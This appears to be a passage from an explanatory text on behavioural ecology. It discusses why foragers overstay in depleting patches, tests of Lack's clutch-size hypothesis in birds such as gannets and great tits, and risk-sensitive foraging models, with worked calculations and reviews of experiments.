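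The simulation shows that predators can make overstaying worthwhile, but not that they cause it in real animals. The result also depends heavily on how the predators hunt. In Joel Brown's 1988 model, which Nonacs compares with his own, a forager leaves when its harvest rate no longer covers the energy it spends, the danger of being in the patch and the value of other things it could be doing. Under that model foragers should leave dangerous patches earlier, and kangaroo rats and fox squirrels did use patches less when the risk was higher. Nonacs suggests that desert rodents might stay longer in each patch where rattlesnakes lie in wait, but respond to owls by spending more time in their burrows. Predation risk can therefore explain both staying too long and leaving too early, so a researcher who invokes it needs to know which predators the animals face and how those predators hunt.

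### Why foragers overstay

Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed three experiments. In two, people collected milk or berries on a screen from supplies that ran down, and in the third, rats pressed a lever for shrinking drinks of sugar water. Both species stayed longer in richer patches and in poorer environments, as the theorem predicts, but they overstayed in all three experiments. Predators cannot be the immediate cause of overstaying in a computer game. A habit that evolved under the threat of predators might persist in a laboratory, but experiments of this kind cannot confirm that.

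Satiety does not seem to explain overstaying either. Garcia, Gupta and Wikenheiser (2023), in *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats*, let ten rats move between two small arenas where sugar pellets arrived more and more slowly. The rats' residence times tracked the optimal times but were much longer, averaging 252 seconds against an optimum of 153. Even the most successful session supplied less food than a rat needs in a day. Females, which are smaller and should fill up sooner, overstayed less than males and earned slightly more pellets per session (55 against 51). The study also found that rats overstayed more in sessions where they earned less, the opposite of what satiety would produce, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because overstaying itself reduces earnings.

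#### Delayed food

Animals often prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, a tendency psychologists call delay discounting. A forager with this preference would undervalue the next patch because it has to travel before it can eat there. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier work in which a preference for immediate food was associated with overstaying. If discounting is the main cause, however, overstaying should be worst when journeys are long and disappear when there is no journey.

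The largest experiment found nearly the reverse. Gancarz, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, tested 1,794 thirsty rats in a chamber with two water spouts. The first drink at a spout was 150 microlitres and each later one was 20% smaller than the one before, with at least 4 seconds between drinks. Switching spouts restored the full amount after a delay of 0, 6, 12, 18 or 24 seconds, depending on the day. The rats stayed longer as the delay increased, but not by enough. They overstayed when the delay was 0 or 6 seconds, left close to the best time at 12, and left too early at 18 and 24. The error was largest at 0 seconds, when there was no switching delay to discount.

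Gancarz and colleagues also calculated how steeply each rat discounted delayed water. Steepness was almost unrelated to how far the rat's time in the patch departed from the optimum (correlations of −0.05 in males and −0.13 in females). It was more strongly related to errors in the size of drink at which the rats left (0.56 and 0.64), but the discounting scores were calculated from those same drink sizes, so the two measures were necessarily related. The effect of the delays is better evidence, and it counts against discounting as the main cause in this experiment.

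The set-up may explain part of the pattern. With no delay, a rat should switch after every drink. It cannot leave sooner than that, so any variation in its behaviour counts as overstaying, much as variation produces partial preferences in the diet model. This would not explain why the rats left early at long delays, but memory might. The delays averaged 10 seconds over the week, so a rat that relied partly on its experience of other days would stay too long when the delay was short, leave too soon when it was long, and be about right near the middle. Garcia and colleagues did find that the travel time in one day's session affected how long rats stayed in the next. Gancarz and colleagues suggest instead that the effort of changing spouts mattered more when delays were short.

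#### Uncertainty

A forager that does not know how good its patch is may stay to find out. In *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025), 34 people steered an astronaut around four areas on a screen, opening boxes that held fewer and fewer coins. Over 40 trials, they opened fewer boxes in the first area before moving on and collected more coins in total. They were also more likely to leave an area once they could work out which of the others were rich. Some of their early overstaying therefore seems to have come from inexperience. But the players also learned to move around faster, and quicker travel is a reason to leave sooner.

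Uncertainty does not always lead to overstaying. Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, gave people a visual search task and gerbils a box with two food spouts. In both tasks the chance of a reward started at 50%, 75% or 100%, with no signal to show which, and then fell. The researchers split the people into two equal groups by how long they searched without success before giving up. The more persistent group waited 10.4 seconds on average, by which time their estimated rate of finding rewards was well below their overall average. The other group waited 4.1 seconds on average and left at about the right time or slightly early.

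The gerbils also left on time or early, although they faced the same kind of uncertainty. Güldener and colleagues describe the gerbils' timing as optimal, but in several cases the estimated reward rate when they left was significantly above the average. The estimate is rough, since it is 1 divided by the time since the last reward. The experiment also cannot show that people are more prone to overstay than gerbils, because searching a screen and poking a spout differ in too many ways.

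Uncertainty that comes from inexperience should also fade with practice. Subjects in the three experiments that Scholey and colleagues reanalysed had practised beforehand but still overstayed, and their leaving times were no less variable in the second half of their time in an environment than in the first.

#### Noisy choice

The theorem implies that a forager in identical circumstances will leave at exactly the same moment every time. Real foragers do not. For a given kind of patch, the standard deviation of a subject's leaving times in the three experiments was typically between 20% and 50% of the average stay. Scholey and colleagues modelled this by making departure a matter of chance. At each step the forager leaves with probability

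p = 1 / (1 + exp(c + Br))

where *r* is the reward it is getting from the patch, *B* is the weight it gives to that reward, and *c* is a constant bias. For almost every subject the fitted value of *c* was negative, a bias towards leaving. Leaving is as likely as staying when *r* = −*c*/*B*, so a larger *B* means that the forager waits for a lower reward before it goes.

Under the formula, when rewards fall exponentially, as they did in the two human experiments, increasing the starting reward or *B* delays departures without spreading them out. People should therefore leave rich patches later than poor ones but with no more variation in timing, and they did. In the rat experiment, rewards fell by a fixed amount each time, and a larger *B* then makes the change from staying to leaving more abrupt. The rats had a lower *B* in the richer environment, so their departures should have been more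 variable there, and they were, even though their stays were shorter. These results are good evidence that chance plays a part in the decision itself, though the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had not fitted *B* and *c* to the same leaving times and had tested more than eight rats.

Noise alone does not explain overstaying, because the formula can produce the right average stay with suitable values of *B* and *c*. Scholey and colleagues propose that foragers set *B* from the average reward rate in their environment and set it too high. This proposal describes the error but does not explain why foragers would make it.

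Animals may overstay because leaving too early lowers their intake rate more than leaving too late by the same amount. Simonelli and colleagues list this earlier proposal and a related one, that overstaying reduces the losses from variable behaviour. Scholey and colleagues measured enough variation for this to matter. In the worked example, missing the target by 5 minutes either way is a standard deviation of nearly 40% of the average stay, and it justified overstaying by 15%. But Garcia's rats overstayed by about 65%, far more than the same degree of noise would justify in their case. The asymmetry also cannot explain why the rats at the water spouts erred most when there was no delay, since leaving early then barely lowers the intake rate.

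#### Small losses

Some overstaying may persist because it reduces intake so little. With a 6-second delay, a rat at the water spouts does best to leave after two drinks, which gives it 27 microlitres a second. Staying for a third lowers this to 26.1, a loss of about 3%. With a 24-second delay, the best number of drinks is five, and taking a sixth lowers the rate by about 0.2%. Gancarz and colleagues acknowledge that such small differences may have contributed to the rats' errors. Garcia and colleagues likewise could not rule out that their rats had settled for a good-enough strategy, and they recommend experiments in which a poor strategy makes the animal lose more food.

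## How many eggs to lay: Lack's hypothesis

The feeding models use energy as the measure of success and assume that more energy leads to more offspring. A model of clutch size can use the number of offspring directly, and researchers can test it by moving eggs or chicks between nests. In 1947, David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young. Many biologists at the time believed that animals limited their families so that the population would not exhaust its food. Godfray, Partridge and Harvey (1991), in *Clutch Size*, credit Lack with seeing that selection among individuals would normally outweigh any such benefit to the population.

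### Working out the best clutch

Suppose that each chick in a brood of *n* survives to leave the nest with probability 1 − 0.08*n*, so that every extra mouth lowers the chances of all the others. The number of survivors is

S(n) = n(1 − 0.08n)

The derivative is 1 − 0.16*n*, which is zero at *n* = 6.25. Birds lay whole eggs, and a clutch of 6 yields 3.12 survivors, compared with 3.08 for a clutch of 7. Six is therefore the Lack clutch, the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young from a single brood.

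Maximizing the yield of one brood also maximizes lifetime fitness if the animal breeds only once, or has so few chances to breed that it should make the most of each. Godfray and colleagues describe parasitoid wasps that inject a single egg into another insect, where it divides into up to several thousand genetically identical larvae. Because there is no sibling rivalry and the number of larvae doesn't affect the mother's future breeding, theory predicts the Lack clutch. These wasps do have the largest broods of any parasitoid wasps, though that alone doesn't show that they reach the exact optimum.

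Most birds can breed again, and a large brood may wear them out. Let the parent's chance of surviving to the next season be 0.5 − 0.04*n*, and let a surviving parent be worth as much to its fitness as 6 fledged chicks. An adult is worth several fledglings because most fledglings die before they breed. Fitness is then

W(n) = n(1 − 0.08n) + 6(0.5 − 0.04n)

The derivative is now 0.76 − 0.16*n*, which is zero at 4.75, and the best whole number is 5.

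| Clutch | Chance that each chick survives | Surviving chicks | Chance that the parent survives | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 4.76 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 4.80 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 3.12 | 0.26 | 4.68 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 3.08 | 0.22 | 4.40 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 2.88 | 0.18 | 3.96 |

The sixth egg adds only 0.12 of a surviving chick and lowers the parent's chance of survival by 0.04, so it is worth laying only if a surviving parent is worth less than 3 chicks. The fifth egg adds 0.28 of a chick, so 5 is the best clutch for any value between 3 and 7.

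Insects that scatter their eggs over many sites may lay clutches smaller than the Lack clutch for other reasons. Each further egg at a site brings a smaller return than the one before, and laying it takes time that could go to finding a fresh site. This is the marginal value theorem again, with eggs in place of food. Godfray and colleagues doubt that this time limit is often important, because few insects spend much of their breeding time laying. An insect may also run out of eggs before it runs out of sites, in which case it should maximise the return per egg by laying only a few at each site. The few experiments available by 1991 suggested that insects and other invertebrates lay clutches considerably smaller than the Lack clutch.

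### Adding chicks to nests

Comparing natural broods is a poor test of Lack's hypothesis. A pair with a rich territory may lay more eggs and also raise more chicks, so large clutches look productive even if every pair would do worse with one more egg. Experimenters therefore add chicks to some nests and remove them from others at random, so that the parents of enlarged and normal broods are equally capable on average. They then count the young that leave the nest or, in better studies, those that survive to breed.

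In the table, a bird maximizes her fitness by laying 5 eggs, but she would raise 3.12 chicks instead of 3.00 if an experimenter gave her a sixth. Extra fledglings from enlarged broods are therefore evidence against Lack's original claim, but they don't show that selection has failed to optimize clutch size.

Vander Werf (1992), in *Lack's Clutch Size Hypothesis*, combined 42 brood-enlargement studies and found that enlarged broods fledged significantly more young than normal ones, by an average of 0.55 standard deviations (SE = 0.22, P = .016). Parents could usually raise more chicks than the number of eggs they laid. Food limitation was more likely to appear in longer studies and in species whose young hatch helpless and rely on their parents for food, which is where Lack expected it. A year earlier, Godfray and colleagues had concluded from the bird experiments that most species lay either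 the most productive clutch or slightly fewer eggs.

These experiments have some weaknesses. The mother of an enlarged brood has usually neither laid nor incubated the extra eggs, so the experiment leaves out the effort of laying and incubating them. Many studies use nest boxes, where birds live at unnaturally high densities and suffer less from predators and parasites. McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, add that natural broods often shrink but never gain a nestling. Parents may have no evolved response to an added chick, and they may react to a missing chick as a sign that a predator will come back.

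### The gannet

The northern gannet, a large seabird, lays one egg. Nelson (1964), in *Factors Influencing Clutch-Size and Chick Growth in the North Atlantic Gannet*, showed that Scottish pairs could hatch two eggs and rear both chicks. Eggs in pairs hatched as successfully as single eggs, and 83% of the hatched twins fledged, compared with 94% of single chicks. Parents of twins therefore produced 76% more fledglings than parents of single chicks. The twins weighed slightly less than single chicks of the same age and took about four days longer to fledge.

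Lack suggested that the gannets' food supply had recently improved and that their clutch size had not yet evolved to match. This may be right, but a biologist could explain away almost any failed prediction in the same way. Nelson pointed out that nobody knew how many twins survived to breed, or whether raising them shortened the parents' lives. The adults were beginning to show signs of strain by the time the twins fledged.

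Later work on related gannets suggests that much of the harm from raising twins falls on the young. Cape gannets that fledge at a low weight are less likely to survive their first year. Ewing, Norman and colleagues (2005), in *Preliminary investigation of the costs of incubation in the Australasian Gannet*, cite a study in which Cape gannets with twins worked less hard in a season when prey was apparently scarce, and so avoided losing much weight. They also cite a finding that Australasian gannet twins weighed less than single chicks. But to cancel a 76% advantage, a twin's chance of surviving to breed would have to be only 57% of a single chick's. Nelson's twins were only slightly underweight, so a small difference in weight would have to reduce survival greatly.

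The 76% figure probably also overstates what a gannet would gain by laying two eggs. Nelson's successful twins were the same age, and when one chick was younger, it died. A gannet that laid a second egg some days after the first would often lose the younger chick unless it also delayed incubation until it had laid both. Selection depends on how laying one egg compares with laying two as a gannet actually would, which the twinning experiment did not test.

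### Costs to the parents

Eric Charnov and John Krebs argued in 1974 that birds should lay fewer eggs than the Lack clutch if raising a large brood makes the parents less likely to survive to breed again. The best test so far is *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (Winder, Simons and Burke, 2025), which combines 58 estimates from brood experiments with 20 from natural variation, covering 30 species of birds.

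Parents with experimentally enlarged broods survived less well, but parents that naturally laid larger clutches survived better. Winder and colleagues attribute the second result to individual quality: a bird in good condition or on a good territory can both lay more eggs and live longer. The two effects were about equal in size, so a researcher who watched only natural broods could miss that raising more chicks reduces a parent's survival.

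Each extra chick lowered the odds of a parent's survival by about 5% on average, an effect not significantly different from zero. But one more chick is a much larger increase for a bird that usually raises two than for one that raises eleven. When Winder and colleagues measured each change as a proportion of the species' usual clutch, the effect became significant. At that rate, doubling the brood would cut a parent's chance of survival from 50% to about 43%.

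These figures can replace the invented drop in survival in the worked example. A 5% fall in the odds lowers an even chance of survival by about 1.3 percentage points, instead of the 4 the example assumed. A parent worth 6 chicks then loses 0.08 by raising a sixth chick and gains 0.12, so the best clutch is 6 again. Near the pessimistic end of the estimate's confidence interval, however, the odds fall by 14%, which lowers survival by 3.7 points and returns the best clutch to 5.

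Winder and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they projected the lifetime output of birds that always raised extra chicks. The birds usually gained slightly under the average estimate of the survival cost, but lost in almost every case under the pessimistic one. The projections also counted every chick in an enlarged brood as equal to a chick in a normal one, which makes large broods look better than they are. The paper's title is therefore too strong. McKinnon and colleagues cite the same analysis as strong support for a survival cost, and the cost does seem to be real, but the average estimate is too small to explain restrained clutches by itself.

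Raising a larger brood can also reduce a parent's later breeding, which survival rates don't measure. In experiments that Godfray and colleagues review, birds with enlarged broods were less likely to raise a second brood that season, or they bred later or laid fewer eggs the following year. The harm to parents may also build up. Winder and colleagues mention jackdaws that did worse when researchers enlarged their broods year after year, though that experiment had no comparison group whose broods were enlarged only once.

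Comparisons between species give little support to the parental explanation. Long-lived birds have more future breeding to lose, so they should limit their effort more. But Vander Werf found no relation between a species' yearly adult survival and the result of enlarging its broods. McKinnon and colleagues analysed 313 estimates of how hard parents worked to feed manipulated broods, from 62 studies of 31 species, and adult survival explained almost none of the variation. However, a real pattern would be harder to detect because nearly half of their estimates came from great tits, pied flycatchers and house sparrows, and because the longest-lived species lay only one or two eggs, so a single added chick is a drastic change for them.

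For gannets, the average drop in parents' survival from doubling the brood looks far too small to offset the benefit of a second chick. If one fledgling in three lives to breed, Nelson's twins gave each pair about 0.24 extra breeders. Since a chick carries half of each parent's genes, each parent's chance of survival would have to fall by about 12 percentage points to cancel that gain. For a bird with a 90% chance of surviving the year, the average effect of doubling the brood would be a fall of about 3 points.

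### Costs to the young

An extra chick adds nothing to its parents' fitness if it fledges but dies in its first winter. Pettifor and colleagues (2001), in *The individual optimization of fitness*, followed young from 1,392 great tit nests over ten years, after changing the brood size in 575 of them. Nests with at least two more young than the original clutch fledged 10.96 on average, compared with 8.68 for nests close to their original number. But the extra chicks made the whole brood lighter, and enlarged broods did not produce significantly more recruits, the young that return to breed, in any year. If the two groups produced equal numbers of recruits, each fledgling from an enlarged brood was about a fifth less likely to become one.

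Counting only fledglings would suggest that these great tits laid too few eggs. Vander Werf's 42 studies measured success at or near fledging, so many of the extra young he counted may never have bred.

McKinnon and colleagues' results suggest why the chicks were light. Parents made more feeding visits to enlarged broods, but this increase was only about half as large as the decrease when researchers removed chicks, for the same relative change in brood size. The weight of food they delivered did not clearly change. This last result rests on only 27 estimates, but it fits earlier evidence that hurried parents bring smaller prey. An enlarged brood may therefore have little more food to share than a normal one.

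Some harmful effects of larger broods appear even later. In 1988 Lars Gustafsson and William Sutherland reported that collared flycatchers reared in enlarged broods later laid fewer eggs. Counting only recruits would miss this effect, so a full measure of the parents' reproductive success would need to include grandchildren.

### Clutches that suit the parents

In 1988, Pettifor, Christopher Perrins and Robin McCleery proposed that each bird lays the clutch that suits its own ability and circumstances, an idea known as the individual optimization hypothesis. A pair of great tits that can feed nine chicks may do best with nine eggs, while a weaker pair may do best with six. If the hypothesis is right, the most productive clutch size in a population will be larger than the average, because only the most capable pairs lay that many eggs. A weaker pair that did the same would raise fewer young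 than it would from a smaller clutch.

The hypothesis predicts that any change to a pair's own clutch size will reduce its success. In the ten-year study, the fitted curve for recruits peaked at 0.42 extra young, which was not significantly different from zero. Birds can only lay whole eggs, and the original clutch is closer to that peak than a clutch with one more egg would be. Pettifor and colleagues also found that, among birds rearing broods of the same size, those that had originally laid more eggs produced more recruits. The hypothesis predicts this result if capable birds lay larger clutches.

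Pettifor's group and Nadav Nur analysed the same great tit data with different statistical methods and reached opposite conclusions. Godfray and colleagues thought that only further analysis could settle the disagreement.

There is good evidence that birds adjust their clutch size to some extent. They often lay fewer eggs in crowded years, and Both, Tinbergen and Visser, in *Adaptive Density Dependence of Avian Clutch Size*, attribute at least part of this to adjustment by individuals. Extra food can lead to larger clutches, but Godfray and colleagues warn that a hungry bird may lay fewer eggs because it is too weak to make more, whether or not a small clutch is best for it. The evidence that each bird lays exactly the best number for itself comes mainly from one large study.

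Individual optimization also can't explain on its own why experimentally enlarged broods produce extra fledglings. It predicts that enlarging a brood will reduce the pair's fitness, so some harm to the chicks or the parents must outweigh the gain in fledglings.

#### Condition that offspring do not inherit

In most of the bird populations measured, individuals that lay more eggs also leave more offspring, and clutch size is partly heritable, so clutches should be getting larger. Trevor Price and Liou showed that they need not be if both clutch size and breeding success depend on something that offspring don't inherit, such as how well fed the mother is.

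Suppose that half the females are well fed, lay 7 eggs and raise 4 young, while the other half are poorly fed, lay 5 eggs and raise 2. The average clutch is 6 eggs, but the average young bird comes from a clutch of 6.33, so selection seems to favour larger clutches. But if daughters from both groups have the same even chance of being well fed, half of them will lay 7 eggs and half will lay 5, and the average clutch will still be 6.

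Winder and colleagues found that birds with naturally large clutches survive better, which fits this account. The puzzle has other possible explanations, including genetic correlations between clutch size and other traits. Godfray and colleagues also suggest that ornithologists tend to study good habitats, where immigrants from poorer ones may keep clutches below the local optimum. Price and Liou's argument explains why natural clutches can look too small, but not why parents fledge more young when an experimenter gives them extra chicks.

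### Bad years

A large clutch may do well in most years and disastrously in a few. Because numbers multiply from one generation to the next, the long-run growth of a family line in varying conditions depends on the geometric mean of its yearly success (for two years, the square root of the product of the two values). Suppose that all adults die after breeding, and that small clutches leave 1.2 surviving young per adult in good years and 0.9 in bad ones, while large clutches leave 1.6 and 0.6. Large clutches have the higher arithmetic mean, 1.10 against 1.05, if good and bad years are equally common. But after one good year and one bad year, the small-clutch line has grown by 8% and the large-clutch line has shrunk by 4%.

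Mark Boyce and Perrins used this reasoning in 1987 to explain why great tits lay smaller clutches than the most productive size. Their calculation could account for the difference, but Godfray and colleagues questioned its definition of fitness in a population where adults of several ages breed together. Pettifor's group also claimed to find different patterns in the same data.

The ten-year experiment gives further reason to doubt that only bad years keep clutches small. If that were so, enlarged broods should produce more recruits in good years. The effect of enlargement varied significantly between years, but enlarged broods had no significant advantage in any year. Each year had fewer nests than the whole experiment, however, so Pettifor and colleagues could have missed a modest advantage.

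Bad years are an even less likely explanation in long-lived birds. A parent that survives a failed season can try again, so the best clutch size is closer to the one with the highest ordinary average. Nelson thought disastrous years were unlikely to have kept gannets to one egg, because the advantage of twins was so large.

### Laying and incubating

Most brood experiments give parents eggs or chicks that they did not produce, so these experiments can underestimate how much a large clutch reduces the parents' fitness. Other researchers have induced females to lay extra eggs. Ewing and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Ruedi Nager and co-workers in which females that produced more eggs lost future fitness. This is direct evidence of a harm that experiments cannot detect by moving chicks between nests.

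Experiments on incubation have given less clear results. Ewing and colleagues swapped eggs between the nests of Australasian gannets so that some birds incubated for 10 to 20 days and others for 70 to 80, instead of the usual period of about 45. They found no significant differences in the adults' weight changes or in hatching success, and no lasting difference in chick size. The samples were small, with 16 eggs exchanged in each direction, and the study did not measure the adults' later survival. It also varied the length of incubation rather than the number of eggs. In an earlier experiment on the same species, a second egg slightly lowered the temperature of the clutch.

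Egg production probably does not limit gannets to one egg. Of 56 pairs of Australasian gannets that lost their first egg or failed to hatch it, 31 laid another. Many gannets can therefore lay twice in a season, though doing so may reduce their fitness.

### Small costs together

The sixth egg in the worked example adds so little that several small costs could together cancel the gain. The average survival cost from the experiments takes away 0.08 of the 0.12 gained. If crowding also lowers the fledglings' later survival by 2%, the parent loses another 0.06, and 5 eggs become slightly better than 6. Neither cost alone would cancel the gain, and a study of ordinary size would probably not detect either one.

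Few researchers have measured several of the fitness losses from larger broods in one population. Winder and colleagues cite studies of kestrels and great tits that did, and these concluded that the usual brood size was best only when all the losses were combined. The most credible explanation for clutches below the most productive size at fledging is therefore reduced survival and breeding success among the young, together with smaller losses to the parents. Making eggs probably adds to these losses. Individual adjustment is a credible explanation for why pairs in the same wood lay different numbers of eggs, though its precision remains in dispute. Differences in condition can make selection seem to favour larger clutches when it does not. Bad years may matter in short-lived birds, but the experimental support is weak.

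## Risk of starvation and changing reserves: state-dependent models

In the diet model and the marginal value theorem, the best behaviour is the same for a hungry animal and a well-fed one. But a small bird that ends a winter's day with too little fat will die in the night, however much food it finds on an average day. Its best choice may therefore depend on its state, such as how much fat it carries, and on how much daylight is left. The simplest state-dependent models deal with variable food supplies.

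### Variable food

An animal that maximizes its average intake should be indifferent to how much its meals vary. Stephens gives the example of two options that both yield 10 joules a minute on average, but with standard deviations of 10 and 1,000 joules. The model predicts no preference between them.

Animals often prefer one of two options that have the same average but differ in variability. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, describe bumblebees that could visit artificial flowers of two colours. Flowers of one colour always held 0.1 microlitres of nectar, while those of the other held 1 microlitre a tenth of the time and were otherwise empty. The bees strongly preferred the constant flowers. Thirsty pigeons, however, preferred a key that gave water after a variable wait averaging 15 seconds to one that always took 15 seconds. Researchers in this field use "risk" to mean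 this kind of variability, not danger from predators. They call an animal risk-averse if it prefers the steadier of two options with the same average, and risk-prone if it prefers the more variable one.

Some of these preferences may have a simpler cause. A bee takes longer to drink a large drop of nectar than a small one, but not proportionally longer, so two kinds of flower with the same average volume can give different average rates of intake. Kacelnik and Bateson point out that experiments that varied the nectar's concentration but not its volume found no risk sensitivity in bees. But unequal intake rates cannot explain all the results from other animals.

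Risk sensitivity makes evolutionary sense if fitness does not rise in proportion to food. Suppose an animal can choose between four seeds for certain and a gamble with an even chance of one seed or seven. If the value of a meal is the square root of the number of seeds, the certain meal is worth 2 and the gamble is worth (1 + 2.65)/2, or about 1.8. The animal should take the four seeds, because losing three would hurt it more than gaining three would help. If value is instead the square of the number of seeds, the certain meal is worth 16 and the gamble 25, so the animal should gamble. In general, variability lowers average value when the value curve flattens out and raises it when the curve gets steeper, a mathematical result called Jensen's inequality.

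### The energy-budget rule

If a bird must reach a certain level of reserves by nightfall, any amount of food below that requirement is worthless and any amount above it is enough, so the bird's value curve has a single step. Stephens derived the best choice for such a bird in 1981.

Let the bird need *R* units of food, and let its total intake by dusk follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The chance that it falls short is

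P(shortfall) = Φ((R − m)/s)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The bird can choose between a steady food source and a variable one with the same mean, so it controls only *s*. If it needs more than the mean, *R* − *m* is positive, and a larger *s* makes the fraction smaller and reduces the risk. If it needs less than the mean, the fraction is negative, and a larger *s* brings it closer to zero and increases the risk.

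The table gives the chance of a shortfall when both sources yield 10 units on average.

| Food needed | Steady source (*s* = 2) | Variable source (*s* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16% | 37% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 84% | 63% |

A bird that needs 8 units can expect to get them, so it should avoid variation that might leave it short. A bird that needs 12 will probably die if its intake is close to average, so it does better with the variable source. According to this energy-budget rule, an animal should be risk-averse when it expects to meet its requirement (a positive energy budget) and risk-prone when it does not (a negative one).

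Critics soon pointed out that a bird following the rule would gamble only when it was more likely than not to die that day. In the example, a bird that needs 12 units has a 63% chance of dying each night even if it chooses correctly, so only about one in a thousand would survive a week. Animals in this state should be rare, so selection would have little chance to shape their behaviour.

This objection is weaker if the bird can choose again after each meal, because it can stop gambling once it has had some luck. Gambling is then less dangerous, so more animals should do it. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara showed in 1982 that, with repeated choices, the rule applies to each choice, so the bird should gamble while its expected reserves at dusk are below the requirement and play safe while they are above it.

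### Juncos in the cold

Thomas Caraco and two colleagues reported the first experimental support in 1980. They gave yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice between a feeding station that always provided the same number of millet seeds and one that provided a varying number with the same average. Birds getting enough food to maintain their weight preferred the constant station, and birds getting too little preferred the variable one.

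To keep each bird's intake at the intended level, the experimenters made the bird wait longer after a large meal than after a small one. This was a flaw, because the variable station then varied in delay as well as amount, and animals respond differently to the two.

Caraco's group corrected this in 1990 by changing the temperature instead. One station always gave four seeds, while the other gave one or seven with equal probability. At 19°C the juncos chose the variable station 37% of the time on average. At 1°C, when they burned more energy to keep warm, they chose it 60% of the time.

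Kacelnik and Bateson consider these switches the best evidence for the theory but doubt that the juncos knew enough about the variable station. Each bird had 40 trials a day for three days, and the experimenters chose which station it visited on the first 16 trials of each day. Many birds behaved much the same on all three days, so they must have formed their preferences after about eight experiences of the variable station. An observer with eight trials could estimate a 50% probability only to within about 35 percentage points, and would need 96 trials to get within 10 points.

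Ignorance does not easily explain why temperature changed the birds' preferences, though, because the cold and warm birds had the same amount of experience. The size of the change is a bigger problem, because the rule predicts that a bird will always choose one station or always choose the other, and the juncos did neither. Kacelnik and Bateson add that nobody knows how much a shift from 37% to 60% would improve a junco's chance of survival.

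### How often the switch appears

Kacelnik and Bateson tabulated 59 studies of 28 species. Of the studies that varied the amount of food and changed the animals' energy budgets, 14 found some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch from risk aversion to risk proneness. They suspected that the true failure rate was higher, because journals are less likely to publish an experiment that found no shift. Researchers could also explain away a failure afterwards. For example, a field study of chickadees found risk aversion at two very different feeding rates, and the researcher calculated that the birds had been on positive budgets throughout.

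Some of the more natural experiments supported the models. When researchers removed sugar solution from bumblebee colonies, the bees became more willing to visit flowers with variable rewards, and one of these studies used two species of wildflower instead of artificial flowers. But a similar experiment on honeybees found no preference, whether the colony's stores were high or low.

Support looked weaker in a later review by Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden, which found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies (Houston and Rosenström, 2023, *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*). The proportion of full switches fell from eight in 19 to fewer than one in three as more experiments accumulated, although the earlier review may have used different criteria.

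The rule may have failed in some tests because it did not apply to the animals used. A pigeon can live for weeks on reduced rations, so one poor day of feeding does not threaten it. Kacelnik and Bateson found that small birds switched more often than large ones, as expected if only small birds risk starving overnight. However, all the bird studies that varied delays had used larger species, so the effects of body size and type of variability were hard to separate.

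Animals may also fail to notice the change an experimenter makes. If juncos judge their energy needs by temperature, as they reasonably might in the wild, they could respond to a cold room but ignore a cut in rations. A failed test would then show that the animal uses a particular cue, but not how it behaves in its natural habitat.

*On the origin of risk sensitivity* (2015) proposes a "gradual" budget rule in response to the mixed results, in which preferences change by degrees. This rule fits the 14 partial or complete shifts better than the original rule, and it would fit the juncos too. It is also easier to satisfy, because a small shift in the right direction supports it.

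### Errors of memory

Animals are usually risk-averse or indifferent when the amount of food varies, but when the delay before food varies they are almost always risk-prone, and changing their energy budget makes little difference. This is the clearest pattern in the data, and the budget rule does not explain it. One explanation is that animals remember large quantities less precisely than small ones.

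Psychologists have found that the smallest difference a person or animal can detect is roughly proportional to the size of the thing being judged, a regularity called Weber's law. In scalar utility theory, which applies this law to memory, an animal remembers an amount *m* as a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation γ*m*, where γ is a constant. To choose between two options, the animal draws one remembered value for each and chooses the option with the better value.

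Applied to the juncos' choice, with γ set at 0.4, a figure estimated for starlings, the theory works as follows. The memory of four seeds has a standard deviation of 1.6. The memory of the variable station is a mixture of one seed (standard deviation 0.4) and seven seeds (2.8). A difference between two independent draws has a variance equal to the sum of their variances, so the chance that the variable station seems better is

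½Φ(−3/1.65) + ½Φ(3/3.22) = ½(0.03 + 0.82) = 0.43

When the bird remembers the one-seed meal, it almost never chooses the variable station. When it remembers the seven-seed meal, it should always choose the variable station, but that memory is so imprecise that it fails to do so 18% of the time. Overall, the bird therefore chooses the variable station 43% of the time, although it gains nothing by avoiding variation. With delays, shorter is better, so by the same arithmetic the bird chooses the variable option 57% of the time.

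The 43% is close to what the juncos did in the warm room, but the theory cannot explain the 60% in the cold. Houston and Rosenström note that when the averages are equal and the variable option has two equally likely outcomes, the theory predicts risk aversion for amounts whatever the value of γ. They list 17 results in which animals were risk-prone under these conditions, including pigeons, rats, macaques and people. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002), in *Framing effects and risky decisions in starlings*, started the theory from the general rule that animals avoid variable amounts, but that rule now has many exceptions.

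Scalar utility theory's numerical predictions for delays are also inaccurate. If an option makes an animal wait 5 or 15 seconds with equal chance, a rate maximizer should treat a fixed delay of 10 seconds as equivalent. Scalar utility theory predicts 8.7 seconds, the geometric mean. Kacelnik and Bateson report that animals in such experiments were indifferent near the harmonic mean, 7.5 seconds. Pigeons also chose more consistently than the theory predicts. In one experiment that Houston and Rosenström analysed, the theory predicted that the birds would pick the option with the longer average delay in about a quarter of trials, but they rarely did.

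Kacelnik and Bateson also suggested that risk proneness for delays is a by-product of learning. Food that arrives soon after a signal strengthens the animal's association with that signal far more than food that arrives late. A signal followed equally often by short and long delays might therefore gain more strength from the short ones than it loses from the long ones. Houston and Rosenström object that this assumes the animal averages the effects of all its past rewards. An animal that gives more weight to recent events will value an option more if its good outcomes came last than if they came first, even though the average is the same.

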